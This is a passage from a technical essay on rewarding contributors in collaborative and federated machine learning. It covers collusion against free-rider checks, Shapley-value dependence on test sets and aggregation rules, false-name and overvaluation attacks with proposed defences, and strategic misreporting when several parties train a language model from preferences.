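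Colluders can do better by agreeing on random signs in advance and skipping the training. The proof doesn't cover this strategy, because the signs don't depend on anything the colluders learned. In the example, the two colluders match on every parameter, so each earns 0.5 when the server pairs them and nothing when it pairs them with honest contributors. If the server averages over all pairs, each colluder earns 0.125. Each honest contributor earns only 0.09 and also pays for its training. To rely on these payments, a consortium would need to prevent such agreements, or at least look for pairs whose reports match suspiciously well.

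Paying for agreement also disadvantages specialists. If one contributor has only class A data and another has only class B data, their reports contain no shared information and the reward falls to zero. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement* treats this as correct, since neither contributor can validate the other's reports. But a hospital with the only data on a rare disease would then earn nothing for it.

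### Real data with an agenda

A contributor can pass all these tests and still pull the model towards its own goals. Suppose the bank that would rather block honest payments than miss a fraud has six million real transactions, and labels every doubtful one as fraud. It does all its training, so the counts of its weight changes look normal. Its records include plenty of honest and fraudulent payments, so its updates are varied. The banks agree about most transactions, so the signs of its updates usually match theirs. Under accuracy shaping, it has more than enough data to earn the full model. If the server weights contributors by dataset size, every record it adds also gives its view of doubtful payments more influence.

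## What a Shapley valuation computes, and how the test set decides it

If the bank that labels every doubtful payment as fraud passes the checks for free riding, a consortium might instead measure how much the bank's data improve the model. That requires a test set, and someone has to label the doubtful payments in it. The bank's six million records may look very valuable if those payments are labeled as fraud, but harmful if they are labeled as legitimate.

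The usual way to turn test scores into credit is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of joint work. Imagine that contributors join one at a time, and that each gets credit for the change in the score when it joins. That credit depends on who has joined already, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

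Here n is the number of contributors, and the sum covers every group S, or coalition, that leaves out contributor i. The number of members in S is |S|, and the utility function v gives the score of a model trained by a coalition. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three contributors, it is 1/3 when i joins first, 1/6 when i joins second after a particular one of the other two, and 1/3 when i joins last.

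### The four axioms

The Shapley value is popular because it is the only rule that satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the score of the model that everyone trained together.
- Symmetry: two contributors that would change every coalition's score by the same amount get the same value.
- Null player: a contributor that never changes any coalition's score gets zero.
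- Linearity: if the score is a weighted sum of two scores, each contributor's value is the same weighted sum of its two values.

A simpler rule, leave-one-out, credits each contributor with the amount the score would drop if that contributor left. Suppose two hospitals have identical records of a rare disease. The score wouldn't drop if only one left, so leave-one-out gives both zero credit, although losing both would seriously harm the model. The Shapley value divides the credit between them. It can also credit a specialist hospital that a free-rider detector would penalise, but only if the test set includes patients with the disease that hospital treats.

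The Shapley axioms don't determine what belongs in the test set. Under the null-player axiom, a contributor whose data changes no coalition's score receives zero value, even if that data changes how the model behaves outside the test. For example, if the test set contains no doubtful payments, a bank's labels for them can change how the model treats thousands of customers without changing any coalition's score.

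### One model and three valuations

Suppose contributors A and B want a model's only parameter to be 0, and C wants it to be 3. A coalition's model sets the parameter to the average of the values its members want, and its score is 9 minus the squared distance between that average and a target that the test defines. An empty coalition scores 0.

| Coalition | Model | Score if the target is 0 | Score if the target is 3 |
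|---|---|---|---|
| A alone or B alone | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| C alone | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| A and B | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| C with either A or B | 1.5 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| All three | 1 | 8 | 5 |

With the target at 0, C adds nothing if it joins first. If it joins after A or after B, the score falls from 9 to 6.75, and if it joins last, the score falls from 9 to 8. Its Shapley value is therefore

(1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × −2.25) + (1/6 × −2.25) + (1/3 × −1) ≈ −1.08

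The values must add up to 8, and A and B are interchangeable, so each gets 4.54. Moving the target to 3 reverses the result. By linearity, a test that puts two thirds of its weight on the first target and one third on the second gives two thirds of the first set of values plus one third of the second.

| Test | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 0 | 4.54 | 4.54 | −1.08 | 8 |
| Target 3 | −0.96 | −0.96 | 6.92 | 5 |
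| Two thirds on 0, one third on 3 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 1.58 | 7 |

The trained model is 1 in every row. Each contributor has a third of the weight in it, so if any one of them changed its preferred value by 3, the model would move by 1. Since all three have equal influence, only the choice of test determines which of them counts as "valuable".

If w is the share of the test's weight on target 0, A's value is 5.5w − 0.96 and C's is 6.92 − 8w. The two values are equal when w is about 58%, and C's is negative if less than about 14% of the test concerns the target C prefers. Even a test drawn equally from all three contributors gives C a lower value than A, because two of the three want 0, which puts w at 67%.

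Shapley values also omit much of the information in the coalition scores. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) gives an example of infinitely many three-player utility functions whose Shapley values are all zero, although the pairs' scores can be anything. Shapley values are linear, so adding any of these functions to the scores in the table leaves the values unchanged. A firm therefore can't tell from the values alone whether it would do better in a smaller consortium.

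### The cost of exact values, and the shortcuts

Finding exact Shapley values for n contributors means scoring all 2ⁿ coalitions, which normally requires training a model for each non-empty one. For the 13 institutions in Swift's test, that would be 8,191 models. If each took a day to train, training them all on one system would take 22 years. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) divides the shortcuts into those that score fewer coalitions and those that reduce the computation needed for each score.

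The simplest way to score fewer coalitions is to sample joining orders at random. This is accurate with enough samples, but a small sample can break the axioms. Suppose the server in the example samples only the orders A, B, C and C, A, B, with the target at 0. The estimated value is 7.88 for A and 0.63 for B, even though A and B are identical. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) cites earlier work showing that estimates of Shapley values don't necessarily keep the fairness properties of the exact values.

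Federated learning allows another shortcut, because the server already has an update from each contributor:

1. After each round, the server averages the updates from every coalition, as if only its members had taken part in that round.
2. It scores each of these models on the test set, without any further training.
3. It calculates Shapley values for the round from the scores.
4. It adds up each contributor's values over the rounds, sometimes giving some rounds more weight.

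This replaces thousands of training runs with thousands of tests that take much less compute. But it changes what the score measures. In round 50, the coalition containing only C starts from a model that A and B helped to train, so its score is not what C would have achieved alone. Like the free-rider detectors, the method conflicts with secure aggregation.

Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, score the direction in which each coalition would move the model. In each round, the server trains a copy of the current model on its own validation data, which serve as the test set here. If Δ_S is a coalition's average update and Δ_val is the server's own, the coalition's score is

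v(S) = 1 / (1 + ‖Δ_S − Δ_val‖² / σ)

where σ is normally the squared length of the server's update. The score is 1 if the two updates are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The server estimates Shapley values from these scores by sampling, then adds them up over the rounds.

Suppose the model in the example is at 1 and each update would move it all the way to the value its sender prefers. A and B send −1, and C sends 2. If the server's data favour 0, its own update is −1, and A, B and C are valued at 0.27, 0.27 and −0.53. If the data favour 3, they are valued at −0.17, −0.17 and 0.34. So following the whole course of training doesn't make the valuation less dependent on the test. Kuznetsov and Wang also use the accumulated valuations as weights in the average, so in their method the server's data do change the model.

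### Other choices that change the values

Contributors that agree on which records to put in the test still have other decisions to make. Diehl and Wilson pointed out in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation* (2025) that many of these decisions lie outside the machine-learning task. They measured the effects of three such decisions in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025).

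The analyst must choose how to express the score. Squared error and its square root rank models identically, so it usually doesn't matter which one an engineer reports, but the choice affects Shapley values because they depend on the size of each improvement. The analyst must also decide how to handle coalitions that have too little data to train a sensible model. They might use a simpler model for these coalitions or treat them as having no model. One widely used software package ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default.

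Both decisions can be tried on the example with the target at 0. The table gives each contributor's share of the total.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minus squared distance | 57% | 57% | −14% |
| 3 minus distance | 71% | 71% | −42% |
| 9 minus squared distance, but 0 for any coalition of one | 38% | 38% | 24% |

Under the last rule, C goes from owing money to earning almost a quarter of the total, because it now gets credit for turning a lone A or B into a working coalition. This rule would be hard to justify for banks with millions of records each, but it might be reasonable for clinics with a dozen patients each.

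The remaining decision is how to weigh different kinds of error. Diehl and Wilson use a score called net benefit, T − [p/(1 − p)]F, where T is the rate of true positives, F is the rate of false positives, and p determines how heavily false positives count. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises their weight from 1 to 1.5. Banks that disagree about how many honest payments to block would also disagree about p, so the valuation can't be a neutral way to settle their dispute.

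They tested these decisions on five datasets, valuing individual records rather than organisations. On a credit dataset, they varied the size below which a coalition counts as having no model, from zero to 10% of the records. The gap between a record's highest and lowest payout was about five times the average payout for the median record, and as much as 15 times for some. Across all the datasets and decisions, the choice made determined whether 2% to 5% of records survived a filter that drops the lowest-valued tenth.

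The credit result probably overstates the problem for a consortium of large firms, because even a coalition of one firm has plenty of data. The Banzhaf value, an alternative that gives less weight to small coalitions, produced much more stable rankings than the Shapley value when Diehl and Wilson varied the cutoff. Its rankings were about as unstable as the Shapley value's when they changed how they expressed the score or weighed errors, and those decisions matter just as much for large firms.

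Protecting the privacy of the test records can change the values too. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to test records and valued the training data for a classifier that labels each case by its five nearest neighbours. As the noise increased, the values shrank towards zero and fewer of them were positive. The noise changes which training records are closest to each test record, which spreads the credit more thinly. If every value shrank by the same proportion, contributors dividing a fixed sum would be paid the same, but those paid a fixed price per point would earn less. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that brought the values much closer to the originals on six real datasets, but it uses statistics from a valuation on the clean test records, so someone still needs access to them.

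### Scores that depend on the aggregation rule

The way the server combines updates can also change the values, even with the same test set. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and State, 2024) compares eight aggregation rules, including ordinary averaging, averaging with momentum, a median and Krum. It covers more than 20,000 training runs on four image datasets, with three or five contributors, and calculates the values round by round from the updates.

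In some cases with three contributors, changing the rule shifted one contributor's share by half of the total reward. Ordinary averaging agreed with several other rules on most contributions, but it sometimes differed from another rule by 30% of the total. Large differences occurred whether the datasets were similar or very different in size. If several rules produce equally good models, each contributor has a financial reason to argue for the rule that pays it most.

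Geimer and colleagues measured accuracy by treating each contributor's share of the data as the correct answer. On CIFAR-10 with very unequal dataset sizes, the Shapley calculation under ordinary averaging was off by 13 to 14 percentage points on average for the worst-estimated contributor. When the datasets were almost equal in size, giving every contributor an equal share was more accurate than the Shapley calculation under any of the rules.

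Their later method, *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026), treats the differences between rules as noise around a true contribution. In each round, the server picks one of five aggregation rules at random. It repeats the whole training process many times and averages the resulting scores. The experiments compared 30 runs of FedRandom with one run of each of eight fixed rules in 324 scenarios. FedRandom's scores varied less in 94% of scenarios, and their average was closer to the dataset shares in 85%.

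FedRandom improved consistency much more than accuracy. It cut the standard deviation to a quarter or less, but when three contributors had almost equal shares of CIFAR-10 and trained for two local passes per round, both methods misjudged the worst-estimated share by about 27 percentage points on average. Judging accuracy by dataset size also has a more basic problem. If dataset size is the correct measure of contribution, a consortium can pay by dataset size and skip the 30 training runs. If it isn't, being closer to it doesn't show that the scores are fairer.

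Averaging over aggregation rules can't remove the effect of the test set either. In the example with the target at 0, more runs would only make everyone more certain that C's value is negative.

### Turning values into money

If someone outside the consortium buys the model, the contributors can divide the price in proportion to their values. Competitors often want to keep the model to themselves, in which case there is no outside money to divide. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2022), in *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, have the contributors pay one another instead. Everyone receives the full model, and contributor i receives

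pᵢ = nφᵢ − v(N)

where v(N) is the value of that model. We can think of each contributor as paying the full price, v(N), into a pool and then drawing nφᵢ out of it. The factor n is there because the consortium hands out n copies of the model. The payments add up to zero, and those with below-average values pay those with above-average ones. A contributor that adds nothing pays the full price, like an outside customer.

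Suppose each point in the example is worth €1 million. The payments are as follows, with negative numbers for money paid.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 0 | €5.6m | €5.6m | −€11.3m |
| Target 3 | −€7.9m | −€7.9m | €15.8m |
| Two thirds on 0, one third on 3 | €1.1m | €1.1m | −€2.3m |

Changing the test changes C's payment by €27 million, while the model stays at 1. In the first row, C pays more than the model's full price of €8 million because its data count as harmful under that test. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet rule out such cases by assuming that extra data never make a model worse. That assumption is reasonable when all contributors want the same thing from the model, but not when they disagree as A and C do.

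A hospital with useful data may not be able to afford the full model. Under Nguyen, Low and Jaillet's scheme, such a contributor pays what it can and receives a weaker model. Contributors that can afford the full model still get it, though they may receive less money from the one that couldn't pay in full.

### Turning values into better or worse models

Some consortia don't want to exchange money at all. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, give contributors models of different quality. A trusted party holds all the data, and the value of contributor i's model is

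rᵢ = (φᵢ/φ*)^ρ × v(N)

where φ* is the highest Shapley value in the group. The contributor with that value always gets the best model. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much worse the others' models are.

In their example, one party's data are worth 7 alone, the other's are worth 5, and together they are worth 8. The Shapley values are 5 and 3. With ρ = 1, the second party gets a model worth 4.8, less than the 5 it could get by training alone. It does at least as well as it would alone if ρ is at most about 0.92. With ρ = 0.5, its model is worth 6.2, and with ρ = 0, both parties get the full 8. Keeping everyone in the consortium can therefore require rewards that are not strictly proportional to contribution.

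To make a weaker model for one recipient, the trusted party adds random noise to the answers in everyone else's data before training the recipient's copy. It leaves the recipient's own data clean, so retraining on them later doesn't help. In tests on diabetes records and house prices, most copies predicted better than a model trained on the recipient's own data, but about 15% predicted worse.

When contributors want different things, this penalty can give the punished contributor a model closer to the one it wanted. If a consortium used it to punish C for a low value, and the training allowed for the noise, C would receive less information from A and B. C's copy would then rely less on their data and move from 1 towards 3.

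Rewarding contributors with money or models does not change the data or the objective used to train the best model. If C dislikes how that model treats customers, a payment may compensate C, but the model will still treat customers the same way.

In one scheme, the Shapley value does measure a contributor's weight in the result. *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers firms that keep their models private and share only predictions, which a host combines in a weighted average. The scheme defines a coalition's value as the total weight of its members, so each firm's Shapley value is its own average weight. In the example, A, B and C would each get a third under any test.

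Hu and colleagues justify this by proving an upper bound on the combined model's error that depends on each firm's error multiplied by its weight. But giving a bad model a lot of weight raises that bound. Weight therefore indicates usefulness only if the method for choosing the weights already favours better models, and the firms would still have to agree on that method.

### Agreeing on the test in advance

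A defender of Shapley values could reply that every valuation depends on what people want, and that this method at least makes the choices explicit. Rivals can agree on the test records, the score, the aggregation rule and the treatment of small coalitions before training starts, which leaves them much less to argue about later than a vaguer promise to reward everyone fairly. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet argue that when a set of fairness axioms allows only one payment scheme, parties that accept the axioms can't disagree about which scheme to use.

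Linearity makes the negotiation easier. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) argues that it makes valuation more transparent, because contributors can divide a score into parts and calculate their shares of each part separately. A consortium could publish one set of values for each bank's customers and leave the weights to negotiation. In the example, the banks would then only have to agree on w, the share of the test's weight on target 0.

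But the contributors still have to choose w. Raising it by ten percentage points raises A's value by 0.55 and lowers C's by 0.8, so no change benefits both. If they know roughly how their data differ, they can work out which test favours them before anyone trains a model. Majority voting would let A and B set w to 1 and leave C owing money.

Diehl and Wilson accept that the axioms can justify a division of rewards, but only if the people affected agree on how to define and score the alternatives. They suggest standards for particular industries, processes for reaching consensus, and records of how each valuation was made. A rule from outside the consortium could help, such as a regulator's requirement that the test match the customers the model will serve. This would give C's customers a definite weight, but the regulator would be deciding whose errors count.

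Sim and colleagues doubt that contributors can always agree on a test set. In their example, two private hospitals work together to predict diabetes, but one cares most about accuracy for women and the other about accuracy for young patients. Sim and colleagues therefore measure information gain, how much a coalition's data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. This requires no test set, though they say they would prefer to measure accuracy on a common one if the parties could agree on it.

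Information gain avoids the dispute over the test, but it can ignore differences in what the contributors want. In the simplest case, where the model estimates an average and the amount of noise in the data is known, the gain depends on how many records a contributor has and not on their contents. If A, B and C have the same number of records, they get equal values whether they want 0, 3 or 300.

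## How contributors can inflate their Shapley values

The Shapley value takes whatever score the contributors agree on and divides it among the names on the consortium's list, based on how well models trained by different coalitions perform. A contributor can therefore raise its payout without providing better data, either by appearing under several names or by lying while the server trains those models.

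### Several names for the same data

Suppose clinics A and B hold identical records, and a model trained on either clinic's records, or on both, scores 12. Each clinic's Shapley value is 6. Clinic A then submits a copy of its records through a subsidiary, so the consortium has three interchangeable contributors. Symmetry gives them equal values and efficiency makes the values add up to 12, so each gets 4. Clinic A and its subsidiary together get 8, although the copy added no information. If A contributed under k names, it would get 12k/(k + 1) in total. Any rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency for the named contributors has this flaw.

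A contributor can also gain by splitting its data without copying any. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, describe two contributors whose data are useless separately but score 1 together, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one of them divides its data between two names, and both parts are required for the score of 1, each of the three names gets 1/3 and the contributor that split collects 2/3.

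Qi and Zhu (2024), in *Mechanism for Collaborative Federated Learning*, proved that splitting data across several names also benefits a contributor when extra data bring diminishing returns. They use a version of the Shapley value in which contributors choose how many records to share. In equilibrium, every contributor registers each of its records under a separate name. This slows training because the server has to combine input from many tiny contributors. For firms with 10,000 records each, Qi and Zhu's bound on the number of communication rounds is about 1,000 times higher than if each firm used one name.

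The problem is more realistic in open data marketplaces than in a consortium of five banks, which would notice 50,000 new members. Qi and Zhu cite a press report that some marketplaces had found several accounts controlled by one person. But a small consortium can face a milder version of the problem even if nobody lies. For example, a banking group with three national subsidiaries could count as one contributor or three, and the choice changes everyone's payout.

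A contributor who uses false names can change the model as well as the payouts. If the server gives every name equal weight, the contributor gains influence by either splitting its data among several names or copying it under each one.

### Payment rules that discourage extra names

To compare payment rules, suppose hospitals A and B each have two batches of records. A model's score depends only on how many different batches it was trained on: 6 for one, 9 for two, 11 for three and 12 for all four. The table shows A's total payment.

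| How A registers | Shapley | Marginal contribution | Banzhaf | Banzhaf, rescaled to add up to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One name | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| One name per batch | 6.33 | 2 | 6 | 6.26 |
| Two names, each with both batches | 7 | 0 | 6 | 6.86 |

Marginal-contribution payments give each name its leave-one-out score, which is the value lost when that name's data is removed. If A splits its data between two names, it earns less in total, because each batch adds less when the other is already there. If A submits the same data under both names, it earns nothing, because removing either copy leaves the other in place. Qi and Zhu proved that splitting never raises a contributor's total payment under this rule if data has diminishing returns.

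The disadvantage is that the payments don't add up to the model's value. When both hospitals are honest, they receive 3 each, which leaves 6 of the 12 undistributed. An outside company that runs the training could keep the rest, but rivals without such a company would have to divide it among themselves. Dividing it equally among the names would make splitting profitable again, since A would collect 6.67 with two names and 6 with one.

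The resistance to splitting also depends on diminishing returns. In Burnat and Davidson's example, the model needs everyone's data, so each contributor's marginal contribution, and therefore its payment, is 1. The payments add up to 2 although the model is worth only 1, and a contributor that splits its data in two doubles its payment. Qi and Zhu rule this out by assuming that all data come from the same distribution, so that only quantity matters. Data from contributors with different specialities may not satisfy that assumption.

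The Banzhaf value averages a contributor's marginal contributions over all coalitions with equal weight. A contributor using two names always gets the same total as it would under one, because whatever it loses when one name joins after the other, it gains when that name joins first. But Banzhaf values don't have to add up to the model's value either. When A copies its data, they add up to only 10.5, and rescaling them to match the model's value of 12 restores the incentive to copy.

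Even without rescaling, A can get a higher or lower total value by using three names instead of one. If a model works whenever it has any two of A's three batches, A's Banzhaf value is 1 under one name but totals 1.5 under three.

### Grouping duplicates before valuing them

The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and other weighted averages of marginal contributions belong to a family called semivalues. Burnat and Davidson propose to keep a semivalue but calculate it for groups of similar records instead of names:

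1. The server compares the submitted records and links those that are nearly identical.
2. Linked records form a group, and the server removes the surplus copies before training.
3. It calculates the semivalue of each group.
4. It divides each group's value among the names that supplied it, for example by how many distinct records each supplied.

They tested this "quotient semivalue" with eight simulated contributors with 60 records each. One contributor used three names. The table gives its payout as a multiple of what it would have received if it had been honest.

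| Manipulation | Shapley | Banzhaf, not rescaled | Shapley with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits its records | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 |
| Splits and copies its records | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Grouping removed the benefit of copying but didn't reduce the benefit of splitting, because the parts of a split dataset don't have to resemble one another. Only grouping by each record's true owner brought the payout from splitting back to 1.00. Loosening the similarity standard raised that payout to 1.84, because the server then grouped records from unrelated contributors.

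The right similarity threshold for catching near-copies depends on the data. On a scale that runs up to 1, a threshold of 0.90 or higher easily caught near-copies of photographs. For news articles, a threshold of 0.90 or lower worked, but at 0.95 the copies went undetected and the manipulator was paid 1.78 times what it would have earned honestly. Burnat and Davidson predicted a suitable range for film reviews from the records alone.

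Grouping is harder to use in federated learning because the server would have to compare contributors' records, and contributors join on the condition that those records stay private. Grouping can also penalise honest contributors, such as two hospitals that independently collected records that look the same. Burnat and Davidson proved that no rule can both treat such hospitals equally and resist copying unless it has evidence of where the records came from.

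### Lying while the server trains coalition models

A contributor with a single identity can still manipulate the scores. To calculate exact Shapley values in federated learning, the server relies on the contributors to train a model for every coalition. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) showed how a contributor can exploit this reliance once the main model is finished.

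Suppose the server values each of the hospitals' four batches separately, so that it can leave out bad ones next time. When a coalition contains only one of A's batches, the server asks A to train on that batch alone but can't see which data A uses. A's total Shapley value is a weighted sum of the coalition scores, and A can work out the weights in advance. A weight is positive when A supplies more than half of the coalition's batches, and negative when it supplies less than half.

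| Coalition | Number of such coalitions | Weight in A's total | What A does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of A's batches alone | 2 | +1/6 | Trains on both batches | Rises from 6 to 9 |
| One of A's batches and both of B's | 2 | −1/6 | Trains on corrupted data | Falls from 11 to, say, 8 |

Each lie changes a score by 3 and adds 0.5 to A's total. Together, the four lies raise A's total from 6 to 8 and lower B's from 6 to 4. They don't change the final model, because the server trained it before the valuation began.

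The same attack works against other linear values. A linear value is a weighted sum of coalition scores, with weights that don't depend on the scores. A contributor can therefore raise the scores that count in its favour and lower those that count against it. Zheng and colleagues add the condition that a lie mustn't raise the other contributors' total, since a contributor's reward often depends on both its own value and that total. They found that a contributor can still attack when the server hides which other batches are in a coalition, by estimating the average weight from the batches it has to supply.

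They tested the attack on seven tasks, including bank marketing, rental prices, photographs and news articles, each with three contributors and three methods of joint training. On average, the attacker's Shapley value rose by 77%, its leave-one-out value by 97% and its Banzhaf value by 51%. These percentages are relative to the average of the honest and inflated values, so a doubling counts as 67%. The attack therefore typically more than doubled the attacker's Shapley value.

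If the consortium uses Shapley values to decide which data to keep, inflated values can also give the attacker more influence over later models. When Zheng and colleagues kept only data with above-average Shapley values, the attack lowered the resulting model's performance by 8% on average and by more than a third on one text task.

### Truth-Shapley and what it assumes

Zheng and colleagues' alternative, Truth-Shapley, works in two stages. The server first calculates ordinary Shapley values for whole contributors, using only coalitions in which each member supplies all its data. It then divides each contributor's value among that contributor's batches with a second Shapley calculation. This second calculation scores each subset of batches by the value the contributor would have received if it had supplied only those batches.

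A contributor can no longer profit from lowering a score, because the score of every coalition it belongs to has a positive weight in its total. In the example, A has no better data than the two batches it is supposed to use, so it gets 6 whether or not it tries to cheat. The second stage still includes models trained on parts of A's data, but lying there only moves value between A's own batches.

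Truth-Shapley keeps efficiency and linearity. It applies symmetry and a version of the null-player axiom to whole contributors and, separately, to the batches of each contributor. Zheng and colleagues proved that no other rule satisfies this set of axioms. Truth-Shapley gives up symmetry between batches with different owners. For example, if A has two batches, B has one, and all three are equally useful, the ordinary Shapley value of each batch might be 3.67. Truth-Shapley would then assign 4 to B's batch and 3.5 to each of A's.

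This doesn't make the values much less useful for choosing data. When nobody cheated, models trained on the highest-valued batches had an average performance of 63.8 with Truth-Shapley and 63.7 with the ordinary Shapley value. When the models were trained on batches with above-average values, Truth-Shapley was slightly worse, at 66.1 against 67.5.

Under Truth-Shapley, a contributor's best strategy is to be honest, given what it believes the others will do. The proof assumes that each contributor believes its full, true dataset would give the highest test score of any data it could submit. Zheng and colleagues argue that a contributor with better data would have used it in the main training to earn a larger reward. They acknowledge that this leaves out contributors that want to damage the model.

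It also leaves out contributors that want a different model from the one that scores best on the test. In the earlier example, A and B want the model's parameter to be 0, C wants it to be 3, and the test's target is 0. If everyone is honest, C's value is −1.08. But C could train the main model on its real data and then submit data that fit a parameter of 0 whenever the server trains a smaller coalition. Every smaller coalition would then get the top score of 9, and C's value would rise to 2.67, the same as A's and B's. C would be paid as much as they are, even though its real data still moved the main model away from the 0 they wanted.

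Truth-Shapley doesn't prevent false names either. If hospital A registers each of its two batches as a separate contributor and B uses one name, A can tell the same lies as before and raise its total from 6.33 to 8.33. Marginal-contribution payments fail in the same way. When the server trains a model without one of A's names, the other name can submit corrupted data and lower the score from 11 to 8. Each name then appears to contribute 4, so A collects 8, compared with 3 for being honest and 2 for only splitting its data. A payment rule can therefore resist splitting and false training separately but fail when a contributor combines them.

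### Scoring contributors whose updates are secret

The server can prevent this kind of lying by building coalition models from the updates that contributors sent during the main training. But it needs to see each update separately, which secure aggregation doesn't allow.

Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, worked out which models a contributor can still test under secure aggregation. After a round, everyone has the old shared model and the new one. A contributor can also add its own update to the old model or subtract it from the new one. It can therefore test four models: one with nobody's update, one with everyone's, one with only its own and one with everyone's except its own. These let it calculate its own leave-one-out score, but the server cannot check the result.

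They propose two scores that use these models. The first, Fair-Private, averages a contributor's leave-one-out score with the improvement its update alone makes to the old model. The server then rescales everyone's scores so that they add up to the value of the shared model. Fair-Private uses more information than leave-one-out but still relies on contributors to score themselves.

In the second, Everybody-Else, each contributor reports the combined contribution of all the others. The server calculates each contributor's score from the others' reports, then rescales the scores as before.

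Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested the scores on three sets of medical images and on CIFAR-10, with nine contributors. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of contributors matched two versions of the Shapley ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Comparison | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values calculated from each round's updates | 0.55–0.82 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.89–0.95 |
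| Shapley values from retraining every coalition | 0.48–0.75 | 0.83–0.98 | 0.84–0.97 |

The rankings were less accurate with more contributors. On CIFAR-10, Everybody-Else's match with the round-by-round values fell from 0.96 with six contributors to 0.86 with fifteen.

A good ranking doesn't guarantee sensible payments, however. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example where three contributors add 0, 1 and 2 to the score of any coalition, and Everybody-Else gives them 0.75, 1 and 1.25. Rewarding the contributor that adds nothing breaks the null-player axiom, which they consider a small drawback given the method's resistance to manipulation. But the drawback grows with the size of the group. If nine contributors' data add up in the same way, one that adds nothing still gets 10.9% of the total, barely less than an equal share of 11.1%. If it registered under two names, it would get 19.8%.

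Everybody-Else can also be manipulated. A contributor doesn't report on itself, but it can understate what the others add, which lowers their scores and, because of the final rescaling, raises its own. In the three-contributor example, the contributor that adds nothing should report that the others add 3. If it reports 0 instead, its score doubles to 1.5, half of the total. In a test by Jaramillo Velez and colleagues with six contributors, one contributor's report accounted for 27% to 31% of each rival's score. They recognise that contributors can lie in this way and suggest replacing the average of the reports with a median or looking for suspicious reports.

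### Which guarantees are compatible

If a consortium can't verify who is behind each name, it can't treat the names symmetrically, pay out exactly the model's value and prevent gains from copying all at once. Verified identities remove this conflict, and banks that have signed a contract together can probably provide them. Truth-Shapley then pays out the full value and deters lies by contributors that care only about their reward. For five banks, it requires 31 coalition models, whereas ordinary Shapley values would require over a million if each bank's data came in four batches.

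But those 31 models include one from each bank alone, and secure aggregation can't hide a bank's update without adding it to others. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues state that no score compatible with full secure aggregation can satisfy both linearity and efficiency. Their scores satisfy efficiency but not linearity, so a consortium that uses them can't calculate values for each group of customers separately and then negotiate how to weight the groups.

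Protecting contributors' privacy also conflicts with keeping the test secret. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026), Sim, Fan and colleagues combine semivalues with a test set that contributors can't see. They prove that this can make rewards fair and make honest data submission an equilibrium for Bayesian models. These models represent uncertainty about their parameters as probabilities. Fair-Private and Everybody-Else can't keep the test secret, because contributors have to run it themselves. A secret test also prevents rivals from inspecting the records that determine their rewards, so they would have to trust whoever chose those records.

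## Contributors who supply preferences instead of data

Competing organisations can also train a language model on their judgments of which answers are good. Two banks might share a customer-service assistant but disagree about how readily it should refund a disputed charge. A test set can't settle this, because the banks disagree about which answers are right.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Most versions assume that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))), where r is the person's reward for each answer. Under this assumption, a person chooses the higher-reward answer 55% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.2, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. Further training makes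 the language model produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its starting point.

### One exaggerated report

Suppose groups A and B share a model that can give two answers, and the starting model gives each half the time. A values the answers at 0.6 and 0.4, and B values them at 0.4 and 0.6. The training rule maximises the total reported reward minus 0.5 times the KL divergence from the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the answers' probabilities have moved:

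KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y and π(y) is the new model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, use the same kind of objective, whose best model has a known formula. In this example, π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)e^(2R(y)), where R(y) is the total reported reward for y and the 2 comes from dividing by 0.5.

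If both groups are honest, each answer has a total reward of 1 and the model doesn't change. If A reports 1 and 0 instead, the totals are 1.4 and 0.6, and the first answer becomes about five times (e^1.6) as likely as the second.

| Reports | Share of first answer | A's true value | B's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A reports 1 and 0 | 83% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| A reports 1 and 0, B reports 0 and 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

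The KL penalty limits the damage. If it were half as large, A's lie would raise the first answer's share to 96%.

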